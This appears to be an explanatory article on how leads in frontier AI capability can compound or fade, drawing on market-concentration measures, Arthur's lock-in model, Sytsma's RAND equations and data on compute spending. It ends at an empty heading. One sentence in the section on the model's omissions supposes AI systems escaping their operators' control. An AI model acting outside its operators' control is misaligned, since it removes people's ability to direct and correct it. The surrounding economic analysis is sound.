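# Feedback loops in the concentration of AI capability, and the risk when a leader falters

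## What a concentrated lead is and how it can be lost

A small number of companies, nearly all of them in the United States and China, build frontier models, which are general-purpose artificial intelligence systems that perform at or near the best level anyone has reached. Most of these models work in language and computer code. Economists and security analysts disagree about how long so few builders will stay in front. Some expect an early advantage to reinforce itself until no rival can catch up, while others point to how quickly rivals have matched each advance so far. A separate dispute concerns what happens if the leading company or country falters, and whether the damage would be worse because so much had come to depend on it.

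In this debate, the leader is the company or state with the most capable AI at a given time, and a follower is any company or state behind it. Among states, the United States has led. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that Chinese models have been an average of seven months behind since 2023.

### The four inputs

Building a frontier model takes compute, data, talent and capital. Compute is the processing power of specialised chips, which limits how large a model a developer can train and for how long. Data is the text, code, images and other material the model learns from. Talent is the researchers and engineers who design the training and find ways to get the same result with less compute. Capital pays for everything else, usually well before any revenue arrives.

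The inputs can partly substitute for one another. Developers short of good text can have models generate more, using compute in place of data. Having one input can also help a developer get another. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, observe that skilled people prefer employers with enough chips for cutting-edge work, so compute helps with hiring. Compute, in turn, requires so much capital that companies have restructured to raise it. OpenAI, which began in 2015 as a non-profit, set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to fund its computing, and by late 2024 Microsoft had put close to $14 billion into it. By comparison, the five largest US technology firms made $400 billion of capital expenditure in 2025, with $660 billion forecast for 2026, according to a 2026 brief from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries.

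### Measuring concentration

Concentration is the degree to which a few actors hold a capability, or an input to it. The usual measure, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage market share. If four firms hold 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of a market, the squares are 1,600, 900, 400 and 100, and the index is 3,000. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so the largest firm here contributes more than half the points with 40 percent of the market. Four equal firms would score 2,500, and a monopolist scores 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, here about three and a third. The US Department of Justice, in *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2024), treats a market above 1,800 points as highly concentrated.

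The economist Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculated the index for successive layers of the AI supply chain and found that it rises steeply towards the physical inputs. Use of frontier models scored about 1,150 in July 2026, and cloud computing 1,410. High-bandwidth memory, which only three firms make, scored 4,174. Advanced packaging, which joins memory and processor into a working AI chip, scored 8,100 because the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC does about nine-tenths of it. The machines that print the finest circuits scored the maximum of 10,000 because only the Dutch company ASML makes them.

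The inputs to AI can be much more concentrated than the models because a monopolist normally sells to every buyer. At the end of 2023, as Korinek and Vipra describe, the chip designer Nvidia supplied every leading developer of frontier models. If all the competitors buy the same chips, the chip monopoly enriches the seller without putting any one buyer ahead. Control of an input leads to concentrated capability when the owner keeps the input or sells it selectively, or when a government forbids the sale. A laboratory could also get ahead of rivals with identical hardware if it had a secret method.

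The ranking of the layers by concentration is fairly secure, but their scores are not. Akimitsu's figure for the model layer comes from traffic on OpenRouter, a single service that passes requests to many companies' models, and he treats it as a stand-in for the whole market. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that concentration in the market for running language models fell from 4,558 points in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, which is still above the 1,800 threshold. The paper calls this "moderately concentrated", which fits only the older threshold of 2,500. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) also finds that compute and hardware are the most concentrated part of the chain, but its score for them is equivalent to only 540 points because it counts business relationships and ignores how much money passes through them.

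A market can be competitive between companies even when two countries dominate it. When Akimitsu groups developers by home country instead of by firm, the concentration score nearly doubles in three years, from about 2,977 points in 2023 to 5,539 in 2026, though the 2026 figure is based on only 23 models.

Market share is also a poor measure of product quality. In November 2024 OpenAI had a large lead in users and revenue. But on a popular leaderboard that ranks models by which answers people prefer, its best model had only about a 55 percent chance of beating Google's on a given request.

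### Months ahead and points ahead

There are two ways to measure how far ahead a leader is. The time lead is the number of months a follower needs to reach the leader's present capability. The capability gap is the difference between the leader's and the follower's capability at one moment, on a stated measure. On a chart of capability against time, the time lead is the horizontal distance between the two curves and the capability gap is the vertical distance.

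Epoch AI measured the gap in both time and capability between the best closed models and open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. From January to May 2026, the open models were on average four months and eight points behind on its index, which combines many tests. Eight points is roughly the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. To estimate the gap in months, Epoch AI took the best open model available each day and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. Under a stricter rule, which requires the open model's estimated score to be higher, the gap is six months. Both methods measure how long ago the best models were at the open models' current level. That equals the time lead only if the open models advance from there to the current frontier as fast as the leaders did. The estimates may also be too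 low, because companies hold back some of their strongest models and because open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones.

A leader's gap in capability and its lead in time can move in opposite directions. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, an online essay that corrects its author's earlier argument, explains this with two identical cars accelerating up a motorway ramp, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If most of the acceleration comes instead from a strong wind blowing on both cars, the distance still grows a little, but the lead in seconds shrinks dramatically. The wind stands for AI research that everyone can read. The lead in time can also shrink while the gap stays the same. If the frontier advances one point a month, a follower eight points back is eight months behind,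 but if everyone's pace doubles, the same eight points amount to four months.

The choice of measure matters as much as the choice between months and points. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) compare a developer whose spending on training compute grows exponentially with one whose budget stays fixed, while both benefit from better chips and algorithms. They prove that on any measure with an upper limit, such as a test scored from 0 to 100, the gap eventually closes because the follower keeps improving as the leader nears the limit. Without a limit, a gap persists unless the measure grows very slowly, more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute.

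This mathematics describes the long run and doesn't forecast next year. It explains how two people can look at the same models and disagree about whether the leader's advantage is growing. A model that gets 99.9 percent of answers right is less than one percentage point ahead of a model that gets 99 percent, but it makes a tenth as many mistakes. Fogelson and colleagues imagine two software engineers. One checks the model's code every few hours, so she wants accuracy over that stretch and will care less and less which model she uses. The other wants to hand over the longest task possible, so for him the bigger model's advantage keeps growing. The gap also depends on subject matter. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page for October 2026 puts open models six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities.

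A large lead, a growing lead and dominance are also different things, and arguments about AI often confuse them. In Epoch AI's earlier measurement, which ran from 2023 to October 2025, open-weight models trailed by about three months and seven points, so the lead of closed models has grown slightly but is still short. OpenAI, by contrast, lost the large lead it had with GPT-4 but was displaced from first place only briefly. In September 2023 Korinek and Vipra described GPT-4 as well ahead of every other model, and by November 2024 sixteen laboratories had passed its original version. OpenAI had improved its models in the meantime and led the leaderboard that month, though Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each briefly held first place during the year.

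A growing lead may stop growing. If it widens from four months to six and stays there, the follower is worse off but still only six months behind. A lead amounts to dominance only if rivals cannot undo it. RAND, an American policy research institute, uses the term "decisive economic advantage" for a situation in which economic feedback widens a lead faster than rivals can close it, so that falling behind becomes nearly permanent. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage" is a stronger condition, a superiority large enough to allow complete world domination.

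### What makes a lead grow or shrink

A reinforcing loop is a chain of causes in which a larger lead makes the lead grow further. Penn State's *Types of Feedbacks and Their Effects* gives the everyday example of a bank account, where more money earns more interest, which adds to the money in the account.

Two savings accounts show what the loop does to a lead. If one holds $1,000 and the other $500, and both earn 5 percent a year, the gap grows from $500 to $525 after a year. But the smaller account always needs a little over 14 years to reach the larger one's current balance. That wait gets longer only if the larger account earns a higher rate. Much of the argument about AI is over whether being ahead lets leaders grow at a higher rate than followers.

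A damping force is anything that shrinks a lead over time. *Thinking in Systems*, an introduction to the study of feedback, gives the example of a cup of coffee, which cools faster the hotter it is compared with the room. Imitation may likewise shrink a large lead in AI faster than a small one, since a follower that is far behind has more to copy. If other forces are widening the lead at the same time, it can also settle at a steady size.

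### Four ways to falter

A leader can lose its lead because it runs out of money, breaks up, or chooses to slow down. A government or an attacker can also stop it, or a rival can overtake it while it is still advancing and has no internal problems. There are good reasons to expect these cases to carry different risks, although commentary tends to group them together as "losing the race".

When a company fails financially, its models, chips and staff remain. Inflection AI, a well-funded start-up though never the leader, lost its co-founders and most of its employees to Microsoft in March 2024 as part of a $650 million licensing deal. If the leader failed, the danger would lie in who ended up with its model and what happened to the customers who had been relying on it.

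A leader that slows down on purpose keeps all of that and can start again. What it spends is time. If the nearest follower is four months behind and keeps its pace, a six-month pause gives away first place, and a two-month pause does not. Whether that makes the world safer depends largely on how careful the follower is. (Declining to release a model is a different matter from declining to build it. A company can do the first and lose no ground in the laboratory.)

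Outside action is likely to be the most abrupt of the four, and it may come as part of a wider conflict. It may also affect a whole country's companies rather than the leader alone. China produces about 99 percent of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in chips, and in 2024 it banned gallium exports to the United States. If such a ban did stop production, it would harm American leaders and followers together, so the balance between the two countries would change but the order among the companies might not. A cyberattack or a government order against one company might instead change the order among the companies but not the balance between the countries.

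AI leaders have often been overtaken, so far with little harm. Google DeepMind took the top of the leaderboard from OpenAI in August 2024, and OpenAI soon took it back with an update. The best available model improved each time, and no customer lost a service. The worry is what a leader might do when it expects to be overtaken. A company might cut short its safety tests, or a state might consider using force while it still has the advantage.

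### How likely, and how bad

Whether concentration increases the danger depends on how likely the leader is to lose its lead and how much harm the loss would do. The expected harm is the product of the two. Suppose that in a crowded field the leader has a 50 percent chance of losing its lead in a given year, and the loss would do 2 units of harm, for an expected harm of 1. Suppose that in a concentrated field the chance is only 10 percent. If the loss would do 5 units of harm, concentration halves the expected harm to 0.5, but if it would do 20, concentration doubles the expected harm to 2. A secure lead therefore doesn't show that concentration is safer unless we also know how much harm losing it would do. This calculation leaves out any harm a leader might do by keeping its lead.

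There is some evidence that concentration makes the loss of a lead less likely but more harmful. The OECD suggests that large firms owning their own AI infrastructure may cope better than smaller rivals with energy shocks, broken supply chains and tight credit, which would make them less likely to lose a lead. It also warns that countries relying on imported AI services become more exposed to disruptions and export controls, which would increase the harm from a loss. For foundation models (the general-purpose models that developers adapt to many uses), the OECD finds that leadership changes hands often and that a place at the frontier of quality and price lasts only a few months. Losing the lead there is likely but, judging by the record, has done little harm, presumably because customers can switch to other models.

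This is not true upstream, and Akimitsu shows why prices give little warning of it. When an input's price rises, the cost of the finished product rises in proportion to that input's share of the cost. If gallium made up a thousandth of the cost of a chip, doubling its price would add a tenth of a percent. But without any gallium, the chip could not be made. The harm from losing an input depends on whether a substitute exists, so an input that accounts for very little of the cost can still be essential.

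Concentration does not always make a loss less likely, though. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) covers market concentration and single points of failure under one heading. A lead that rests on one company and a few data centres may be comparatively easy for a saboteur to end, even if it is very hard for a competitor to overcome.

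## When a lead grows by itself

A lead compounds when being ahead speeds up the leader more than imitation and other damping forces speed up the follower. Economists explained how this can happen long before anyone applied the idea to AI. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, Arthur (1989) studied technologies that improve as more people adopt them, a property economists call increasing returns. He showed that early chance events can decide which technology takes the market, and that the winner may not be the better one.

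*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), an earlier version of the work, begins with an island where cars arrive all at once and there is no rule about which side of the road to use. Drivers don't mind which side they pick as long as the others pick it too. Eventually a chance event, perhaps a dog running into the road, puts one side far enough ahead that everyone joins it.

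The model has two technologies, A and B, and two types of buyer, who arrive one at a time in random order. One type prefers A and the other prefers B, but both like a technology more when more people already have it. Suppose each buyer chooses their preferred technology unless the other is at least ten adopters ahead. Until one technology has that lead, the difference between them moves up or down by one with each buyer, as if decided by a coin toss. Once either is ten ahead, every later buyer chooses it and its lead grows with each sale. Arthur calls this lock-in. If the two start level, each has a 50 percent chance of winning. If A starts five adopters ahead, the standard formula for a random walk between two limits gives it a 75 percent chance.

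A lead does not grow by itself when popularity makes a technology less attractive. Hydroelectric power, for example, gets more expensive as the good dam sites run out, so buyers turn to whichever option is behind. In Arthur's model, the two technologies end up with half the market each.

Arthur's main historical example is the car engine. Petrol gained its edge over steam in North America between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol models were briefly better than steam cars and large manufacturers switched. Arthur cites a 1970 NASA study which found that a modern steam car could weigh about the same as an ordinary car and cost no more to fuel. This is evidence that petrol's success wasn't inevitable, but it doesn't show that petrol was the worse engine.

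Buyers in Arthur's model never switch technologies, whereas many AI users can. Nobody owns the technologies in his model either, so no company can cut prices or keep secrets. Lock-in also depends on the benefits of popularity continuing to grow. If they stop growing, both technologies can survive. To tell whether AI leads compound, we would need to know how much being ahead helps and how quickly the advantage wears off.

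### Two gaps that feed each other

*Decisive Economic Advantage*, by the RAND economist Tobias Sytsma (2026), builds a model around those two quantities. The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, each of which could be a country or a group of countries. It tracks three gaps between them: how good their AI is (technology), how widely their economies use it (deployment), and how much computing capacity they have to run it (hardware). It concerns artificial general intelligence, AI that can do any work a person can, and assumes that it substitutes perfectly for human labour.

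Sytsma measures each gap as the logarithm of the ratio between the blocs, so a constant ratio counts as a constant gap. By this measure, the gap between the two savings accounts earning 5 percent would stay the same.

Without hardware limits, and once any head start is over, two equations describe the contest. Δx is the technology gap and Δz the deployment gap:

Yearly change in Δx = λx × Δx + β × Δz

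Yearly change in Δz = ρ × Δx + λz × Δz

The two λ terms describe how each gap changes by itself. A λ is negative if its gap tends to close, as happens when followers copy the leader's technology or the leader runs out of new places to use its AI. For example, a λx of −0.14 would halve the technology gap in about five years. The other two terms connect the gaps. β is how strongly wider use improves the technology, through the data and experience it generates, and ρ is how strongly better technology increases use.

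If the deployment gap is held at 1, the technology gap settles at β/|λx|, where its yearly gain from deployment equals its yearly loss to imitation. A technology gap of that size would support a deployment gap of βρ/(λxλz). If this is more than 1, the loop produces a larger deployment gap than it started with. So when both gaps tend to close by themselves, the lead still grows if βρ is greater than λxλz.

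To find the speed, suppose both gaps grow at the same yearly rate g. Substituting that into the equations gives (g − λx)(g − λz) = βρ. Two of Sytsma's illustrative scenarios, with their hardware limits set aside, show how different the results can be:

- If both λs are −0.2 and both β and ρ are 0.9, then (g + 0.2)² = 0.81 and g is 0.7. The gaps double in about a year.
- If both λs are −0.25, β is 0.05 and ρ is 0.1, then (g + 0.25)² = 0.005 and g is about −0.18. The gaps halve in just under four years.

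Each gap is the logarithm of a ratio, so doubling the gap squares the ratio. In the fast-growing case, a leader with 10 percent more income than its follower would be 21 percent ahead after one year and 46 percent ahead after two. It would have more than double the follower's income after three years, and a hundred times as much after about five and a half.

The condition doesn't depend on the size of the original lead, so even a huge lead fades in the slow case and even a tiny one grows in the fast case. Sytsma therefore distinguishes a first-mover advantage, which is a temporary head start, from a decisive economic advantage, which depends on the feedback. The latter term covers only economic resources and doesn't imply that the leader can or will coerce anyone.

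If better AI helps to build better AI, λx can be positive. The technology gap then widens by itself, and the lead grows even if developers learn nothing from deployment. At a λx of 0.1, the gap would double about every seven years, even without the rest of the loop.

### When hardware is the limit

A bloc can't run more AI than its chips and power supply allow. In Sytsma's model, a shortage of hardware slows the leader's deployment, but it also creates another way for the lead to grow, because the richer bloc can buy more hardware.

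*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the same loop for a single company or a whole economy: better AI brings in money, which pays for compute, which makes the AI better. According to the paper, the company version is already under way. But this loop alone doesn't make a lead grow. If the leader and the follower reinvest in the same way, both may speed up while the gap between them stays the same.

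What matters for the lead is how far extra income gives the leader extra hardware. Sytsma calls the strength of this link μ. When hardware is scarce, the hardware gap Δh replaces the deployment gap in the technology equation. If capital also moves quickly to where it is productive, the income gap is Δx + Δh, and the equations become:

Yearly change in Δx = λx × Δx + β × Δh

Yearly change in Δh = μ × Δx + (λh + μ) × Δh

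These have the same form as before, with μ in place of ρ and λh + μ in place of λz. The lead therefore grows if βμ is greater than λx(λh + μ), provided λx and λh + μ are both negative.

If hardware in the fast-growing case has a λh of −0.2 and a μ of 0.1, then βμ is 0.09 and the other side is 0.02. The lead still grows, but at about 0.15 a year instead of 0.7, so the gaps take four and a half years to double instead of one.

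That value of μ is very high, though. Sytsma lets μ range from 0.003 to 0.1. The low end reflects cloud spending in 2025 and corresponds to spending about 0.3 percent of GDP on AI infrastructure. The high end corresponds to 10 percent, a wartime level of effort. In this example the lead starts to grow only once μ passes about 0.036, twelve times the low end. The five largest US technology firms were expected to invest $660 billion in 2026, which is about 0.7 percent of world output, though a larger share of US output. The comparison is rough, because μ measures how hardware investment responds to an income gap, not the level of spending. Still, it suggests that reinvestment alone would make a lead permanent only if AI spending rose well above its 2025 level.

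Slow capital markets don't protect the follower much either. They delay the growth of the income gap when hardware is plentiful, but they don't affect whether the technology gap widens in that case.

### Four thousand simulated contests

Nobody knows the true values of these quantities, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn uniformly at random from set ranges. The leader had a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, capital moved either quickly or slowly, and each contest lasted 20 years.

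| Quantity | What it measures | Range |
|---|---|---|
| λx | Whether the technology gap closes (negative) or widens (positive) by itself | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λz | How fast the deployment gap closes by itself | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λh | How fast the hardware gap closes by itself | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | How much deployment improves technology | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better technology increases deployment | 0 to 1 |
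| μ | How strongly extra income feeds into hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |

The lead was self-widening in about 80 percent of runs. This share hardly changed with the length of the head start, as expected, since the condition for a self-widening lead doesn't include it. The head start did affect how far ahead the leader got. The income gap reached a hundredfold within 20 years in 39 percent of runs with slow capital and a three-month head start, and in 62 percent with fast capital and a two-year head start.

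A run can count as divergent and still end with a small gap. In the divergent runs where the gap stayed below a hundredfold, the leader ended on average only 30 percent richer than the follower. A follower could tolerate a gap of that size, even if it was still growing.

Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 had self-improving AI (a positive λx). Hardware reinvestment drove another 80, and deployment alone drove 2. A companion article, also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives a median time to that gap of about 10 years with self-improvement and 14.5 years without it.

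Deployment alone did so little even though its condition is easy to meet with these ranges. Even if both gaps close at the fastest rate allowed, λxλz is only 0.108, and about 65 percent of random pairs of β and ρ have a larger product. The effect was small because growing deployment runs into a shortage of computing capacity, and from then on the leader's progress depends on reinvestment.

### What the assumptions contribute

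The companion article's conclusion from these results, that decisive dynamics "do not require exceptional assumptions", depends largely on the choice of ranges. λx was equally likely to fall anywhere from −0.30 to 0.50, so it was positive in about 62.5 percent of runs. In this model a positive λx is enough to make the lead grow, so most runs were bound to diverge whatever the values of the other quantities.

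By a rough calculation, about 2,500 runs had self-improving AI, and 1,942 of them, or 78 percent, reached a hundredfold gap. Of the roughly 1,500 runs without it, only 82 did, or about 5 percent. The lead faded in about a fifth of all runs. These must all be runs without self-improvement, and they make up more than half of that group. So without self-improvement, the gap in the model narrows more often than it widens.

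The headline figures are shares of the runs, not probabilities, and Sytsma does not present them as forecasts. A hundredfold gap appeared in 51 percent of all the runs, but someone who gave self-improvement a 10 percent chance and accepted every other range would put the chance of such a gap at about 13 percent. The top of the range for λx comes from estimates of how much AI could speed up AI research, combined with assumptions about how much of the gain the leader would keep.

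There is even less evidence for the values of β and ρ. Sytsma describes both as entirely without empirical precedent and uses the full range from 0 to 1 to avoid ruling anything out. Competition between companies hints that β has been low so far. If the link from deployment to technology were strong, OpenAI's large lead in users in 2024 should have kept its models far ahead of Google's, but it didn't. This evidence is weak because Google had its own data and money, and the link may be stronger between countries or for future systems.

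*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) models language-model developers who choose how much to invest. It proves that a trailing developer is sure to catch up if even the least productive kind of investment open to it improves its model by enough. The paper treats this condition as sufficient but not necessary, so a follower that doesn't meet it might still catch up. The two models are compatible, because a lead can grow or shrink depending on how much the follower gets for its effort compared with how much the leader gets from being ahead.

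Sytsma's equations are also linear, so the forces that close a gap stay proportional to its size, however large it becomes. A 10 percent lead can therefore grow into a hundredfold one in under six years. Sytsma notes that if catching up got easier as the gap widened, some diverging contests would converge and others would level off at a very large gap. This makes the growth rates most believable while the gap is small.

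Other omissions could matter as much. The model has only two blocs, so it leaves out alliances and third countries that could sell to both sides or change sides. Sytsma also assumes that AI does what its operators want. A leader that lost control of its systems would lose the benefit of the technology that put it ahead, and perhaps much more. The assumption that AI can replace all human labour matters less than it seems to, because a decisive advantage is still possible in a version of the model where people remain useful, though its timing changes.

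### Acting late

In further simulations, the follower does nothing until the leader's income is five times its own, then adopts one of two policies and keeps to it. "Full-stack denial" slows the leader's research and makes it harder for the leader to obtain hardware. "Ecosystem containment" tries to keep the leader's AI out of other markets, for example through procurement rules and technical standards. Sytsma tested both on the runs that had originally reached a hundredfold gap.

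| Policy, starting at a fivefold income gap | Hundredfold gap prevented, with self-improving AI | Hundredfold gap prevented, without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Medium denial | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Strong denial | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 19.3% |

The low figures for self-improving AI follow from how the policy enters the equations. Strong denial lowers λx by 0.06, but the positive values of λx run up to 0.50, and only about an eighth of them are small enough for the policy to push below zero. In the other runs, the technology gap keeps widening by itself, but more slowly. When it still reaches a hundredfold, it does so only 1.3 years later on average. Reinvestment is easier to stop because the policy weakens several links at once, and the lead fades if the loop as a whole falls below its threshold.

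The 92.8 percent figure rests on only about 80 runs, so it is less precise than it looks. It also assumes that the policy has no downside for the follower and that the leader doesn't retaliate. And a follower can deny the leader something only if it controls something the leader needs, as China does with gallium. Most debate about export controls concerns the opposite case, in which the leader restricts the follower.

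Sytsma concludes more broadly that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. The results support this better when AI improves itself. In that case, strong denial prevents about a quarter of extreme outcomes if it starts early, and the share falls quickly with delay. Without self-improvement, the results point at least partly the other way. Strong denial works about as well at any of the earlier starting points, and moving from weak to strong denial at a fivefold gap triples its success. A follower facing a hardware-driven lead could therefore wait for better evidence without losing much, as long as it could act forcefully later.

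### If a shock puts the follower ahead

By definition, a decisive economic advantage holds only in the absence of large outside shocks. Sytsma doesn't examine what would happen if a shock came and the leader fell behind. An inference from the equations, not a RAND finding, is that the feedback loop would start to widen the new leader's lead instead.

The two-gap equations work the same way whichever bloc is ahead. Both gaps are positive while the original leader is ahead. If a shock makes both negative, every term changes sign, and the gaps grow in the other direction at the same rate as before. In the fast-growing case, a bloc that came out of the crisis 10 percent ahead would have more than double the other's income three years later.

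Arthur found something similar in the market for technologies. A small subsidy to a technology that had lost would achieve nothing, but a large one would make it drive out the winner. No subsidy of any size could reliably keep both in use.

A shock might reverse only one of the gaps. With both λs at −0.2 and both β and ρ at 0.9, adding the two equations shows that the sum of the gaps grows at a rate of 0.7 a year, so whichever bloc is ahead on the sum ends up ahead on both. Suppose the follower's AI becomes 10 percent better than the leader's, but the old leader still deploys 50 percent more. In logarithms, the old leader is behind by 0.10 on technology and ahead by 0.41 on deployment, so it is ahead by 0.31 in total and would regain the technology lead in about three months. If the shock had also cut its deployment advantage to 5 percent, its total would be slightly negative and the follower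 would end up ahead on both.

The bloc with the best model after a crisis is not necessarily the one that benefits from the loop. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that America's real edge over China is having about nine times as much AI compute, not being a few months ahead in research. If that is right, a Chinese company could take the lead with a better model while the United States still held the larger advantage. The company's lead might well be short unless the crisis had also damaged American data centres or chip supplies.

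The loop gets harder to reverse the longer it runs. A leader that is 10 percent ahead would have to lose about 9 percent of its income to fall level. Five years later, in the fast-growing case, it would have to lose about 96 percent. A failure that could change who dominates early in the contest would barely reduce the lead later.

In the slow case, where leads fade, who is ahead after a shock makes little lasting difference, because the new leader's advantage would halve in just under four years, as the old leader's would have. The quantities that determine whether a lead compounds therefore also determine whether losing it is a temporary setback or a permanent one.

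The new leader's lead may not behave exactly as the old leader's did, because the equations use one set of values for the contest and the two blocs may differ. A new leader that released its models with open weights would be easier to copy than a secretive one, which would make λx more negative and might be enough to stop its lead from growing. In the hardware version, the limit applies to the bloc that is ahead, so after a reversal the new leader's chips and power supply would set the limit. The shock could also weaken the feedback loop. If a war destroyed the factories that supply both sides, neither bloc could turn extra income into hardware at the old rate, and a lead that used to compound might begin to shrink.

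## Capital and compute

An AI lead can compound most directly through money. A better model earns revenue that buys more chips and makes investors more willing to invest before that revenue arrives. Since followers reinvest too, this loop widens a lead only if being ahead brings in more money or lets the leader get more from each dollar.

### Money into chips

Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, so outsiders can see the loop in its accounts. *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) reports that revenue rose from $4.7 billion in the first quarter of the year to $11.6 billion in the second. *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (MarketWatch, 2026) gives $16.95 billion for the third quarter, twelve times the figure of a year earlier. Anthropic can't spend all of that on chips. *Anthropic, First Read*, from the investment newsletter Cape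 Fear Advisors (2026), points out that the company counts the full price of sales through cloud marketplaces as revenue, including the cloud companies' cut.

*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) describes how spending on compute turned a second-quarter operating profit of $974 million into a third-quarter loss. Anthropic has also committed to $895.4 billion of compute, about thirteen years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. Williams estimates that its annual revenue must reach hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup the spending. Investors have given it time to try to reach that level, and at the end of June it held more cash than any non-bank company except Google and Berkshire Hathaway.

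OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The same project estimates how much compute five leading developers were using at the end of 2025. The estimates are in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power.

| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (H100 equivalents) | 90 percent range |
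|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000 to 2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000 to 2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000 to 1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000 to 1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000 to 700,000 |

OpenAI's compute had grown about seventeenfold in two years, but Google DeepMind may have had more. Their ranges overlap so much that saying which had more is close to a guess.

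Ownership of AI compute is more concentrated than its use. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone held about a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Analysts expected the five largest US technology firms to invest $660 billion in 2026, thirteen times OpenAI's compute budget. Much of the money in the feedback loop therefore goes to companies that rent compute to several competing labs.

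### One model, many customers

Training a model costs the same however many people use it. Korinek and Vipra's 2024 account of the industry centres on this fixed cost. Adapting the model to a particular use adds a smaller fixed cost, and running it adds a cost for every request. A developer with more customers can spread the fixed costs over more people, which economists call economies of scale.

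The fixed costs of developing a frontier model are large. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate of $130 million for the compute that trained Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023, and a historical trend of such spending roughly tripling each year. If the trend held, a frontier training run in 2026 would cost about $3.8 billion. This extrapolation leaves out the experiments that precede a final run, which used most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024.

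Suppose two developers each spend $2 billion training a model that stays competitive for a year, and each model costs $40 per customer to run.

| | Large developer | Small developer |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | 100 million | 10 million |
| Training cost per customer | $20 | $200 |
| Running cost per customer | $40 | $40 |
| Total cost per customer | $60 | $240 |

If both charge $100 a year, the large developer makes $4 billion and the small one loses $1.4 billion. The small developer would need about 33 million customers to break even. The large one could triple its training budget to $6 billion the following year without borrowing.

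But the advantage shrinks as companies grow. Going from 10 million to 20 million customers saves the small developer $100 per customer, while going from 100 million to 200 million saves the large one only $10. Economies of scale can therefore keep small developers out without giving one large developer much advantage over another, so they better explain why there are few leaders than why there might be only one.

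They also matter less when running the model is expensive. Korinek and Vipra described running costs as relatively low, but in 2025 OpenAI used about half its compute for research and training and half for serving customers. A rival that matched OpenAI's research and training compute, but had half as many customers and served them just as efficiently, would use 50 percent more compute per customer overall. That is a serious handicap, but much smaller than the fourfold difference in the example.

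### Why the market might tip

Korinek and Vipra feared that AI would develop like the digital platforms of the early 2000s. Those markets had a first mover, then a rush of entrants, then years of fierce competition and heavy losses. Eventually most companies gave up and one or a few survivors collected monopoly profits, a pattern economists call tipping.

Scale was one of the forces concentrating AI capability. Suppose the industry earns $40 billion a year after running costs, and each developer must spend $10 billion a year to stay at the frontier. The market can support four developers. If the cost of staying at the frontier triples while the industry's income doubles, each developer needs $30 billion of the $80 billion available, so the market can support only two. Korinek and Vipra thought the balance between these costs and income was pushing AI towards natural monopoly, in which one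 company can serve the market more cheaply than several, but they didn't know which would grow faster.

AI revenue has grown strongly so far. One estimate put the whole generative AI market at $3 billion in 2023, and Anthropic alone took in more than five times that amount in the third quarter of 2026. Costs have also risen sharply, so the outcome is still uncertain, but the market has not shrunk to one or two developers.

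The market has not tipped towards the early leader either. *赢家通吃，还是百花齐放？* (防冷涂的腊, 2026), a Chinese essay, reports that ChatGPT's share of visits to AI chatbot websites fell from 76.4 percent to 52.7 percent in the year to May 2026, while Google's Gemini rose from 8.9 to 27.3 percent and Anthropic's Claude from 1.6 to 8.9 percent. Counting only those three services, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index fell from about 5,900 to 3,600. The market is still very concentrated, with the three services attracting nearly nine-tenths of visits.

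The market could still tip later. Platform markets also went through years of competition before their shake-outs, so we should expect fierce rivalry at this stage if Korinek and Vipra are right. Stronger evidence of tipping would be a well-funded developer leaving the frontier because it could no longer pay for the next model. Korinek and Vipra thought rising costs had already helped persuade the start-ups Inflection, Adept and Character.ai to hand their talent to larger companies in 2024.

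Korinek and Vipra also worried about vertical integration, where a model developer joins forces with a supplier or distributor that can then squeeze its rivals. In 2024 Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and was building competing models, which gave it the means to severely harm OpenAI. That danger has eased because OpenAI now also rents computing power from Oracle and CoreWeave. Chips have become somewhat less of a bottleneck too. Korinek and Vipra cited an estimate that Nvidia had 98 percent of the market for data-centre graphics chips. The Taipei Times (2026) puts Nvidia's share of AI computing power at 60 percent, with Google and Amazon next. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the second includes chips that Google and Amazon designed for themselves, but those chips are themselves a form of competition.

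### Would a leader want to outspend its rivals?

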